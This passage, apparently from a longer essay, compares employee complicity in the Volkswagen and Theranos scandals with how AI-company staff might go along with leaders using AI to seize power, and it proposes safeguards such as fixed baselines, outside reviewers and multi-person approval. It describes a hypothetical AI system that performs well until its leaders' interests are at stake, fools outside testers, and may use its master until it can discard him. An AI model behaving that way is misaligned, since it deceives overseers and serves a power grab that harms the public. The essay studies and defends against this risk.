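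Researchers could distinguish the followership and normalization accounts by asking employees, before any trouble starts, exactly what would count as a betrayal, and asking again each year. If the answers stay the same and employees revolt when leaders do what they described, followership is the better explanation. If employees loosen their definition whenever the company comes close to meeting it, normalization is the better explanation.

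The accounts also differ on newcomers. Normalization implies that newcomers should notice more than longer-serving staff, because they never approved the earlier steps, while Ashforth and Anand's model implies that colleagues will soon teach them to accept what they find. The difference could matter a great deal at a company that doubles its staff every year, where half the employees have been there for less than a year. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz noticed the problems at Theranos as newcomers, but they could test the device on samples with known results. A newcomer to an AI company with many closed projects may not know what the rules used to be.

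### How far the analogy holds

Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, staff at AI companies have heard detailed warnings about this danger. OpenAI was founded partly to prevent it. In an email that became public in a lawsuit and that Kastner quotes, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", meaning one based on artificial general intelligence.

Such warnings make ethical fading less plausible, but they may also give employees an excuse to go along with a power grab. People who fear that somebody will use AI to take over the world have a reason to want their own leaders to do it first. Recognising the power grab might not stop employees either, since Volkswagen's engine department recognised the cheating in 2006 and went ahead anyway.

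*MIT Professor Says After a Few Drinks, Anthropic Employees Start Talking* (Landymore, 2026) reports a claim by the physicist Max Tegmark that Anthropic researchers talk about overthrowing the US government and already use the euphemism "alignment without control" as a code phrase for it. This is very weak evidence of a plan, because it is one critic's account of private conversations and the phrase can also mean, innocently, that an AI system with good values would behave well without anyone controlling it.

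A more serious difference is that outsiders would have a harder time detecting the wrongdoing. Emissions measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cars, and a doctor could repeat a suspicious Theranos test at another laboratory. An AI system loyal to the company's leaders might do excellent work for everyone until those leaders' interests were at stake. In Kastner's scenario, rival companies do test the system, but by then it is capable enough to fool them. Exposure would therefore depend more on insiders, while their number was falling.

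The would-be dictator also has a problem that Volkswagen's managers did not. Kastner notes that an AI system that serves its master looks the same from outside as one that is using him until it can discard him. This uncertainty might deter some leaders, and a worried employee can use it to appeal to the leader's own interests.

### Safeguards against gradual compliance

If people judge each exception against the last, the remedy is a fixed baseline. A board could keep a dated list of everyone with unrestricted access to the strongest models and compare every new exception with that list. The arithmetic behind this is sound, but Reeck and Ariely's dots task provides only thin experimental support.

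If staff follow leaders until they recognise a betrayal, limits written in advance would help. These limits have to be specific, such as a rule that no model may give one person's instructions priority over the law. They also have to be hard for leaders to change alone, because a company can withdraw its commitments, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Employees could also write down privately what would make them resign, though the results from the Amsterdam students suggest that such promises may not predict much.

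Outside reviewers make the most sense as a safeguard against goal pressure and institutionalized corruption, because they don't face the company's deadlines or share its excuses. Kingshuk Das, who had approved none of Theranos's tests, is encouraging, but he is only one example and was supported by a federal inspection. At an AI company, reviewers would need access to the training data as well as the finished model. Even then, they would depend on complete records, which a chief executive might be able to alter.

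Kastner therefore recommends tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at the company, and rules of conduct that also apply to the AI systems used internally. He would spread knowledge of the security system so that no single person or AI understands all of it. Requiring several people to approve special access would restore some of the old need for cooperation. But if three people each signed independently and as readily as the Amsterdam students did, all three would sign about 45% of the time, so signatures are a weak safeguard unless the signers know what the access is for.

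AI reviewers could make scrutiny much cheaper. The bias that *Loyalty Capture* found suggests the reviewers should not report to the executives they watch, although this is an inference from trials about investments.

The natural remedy for obedience is having allies whom employees already know they can turn to. This remedy has the best experimental support, from the version of Milgram's experiment in which two colleagues refused to continue. An employee at the imaginary company would need to know before a crisis which colleagues and which outside official they could consult, and what they could lawfully tell them, because allies are hard to find once a closed project has begun. The remedy for ethical fading is plainer language, such as a question on an access form about who could do what without anyone else knowing. Moral reminders have a poor record in experiments, so the form may be useful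 mainly because it gives a reviewer a written answer to check.
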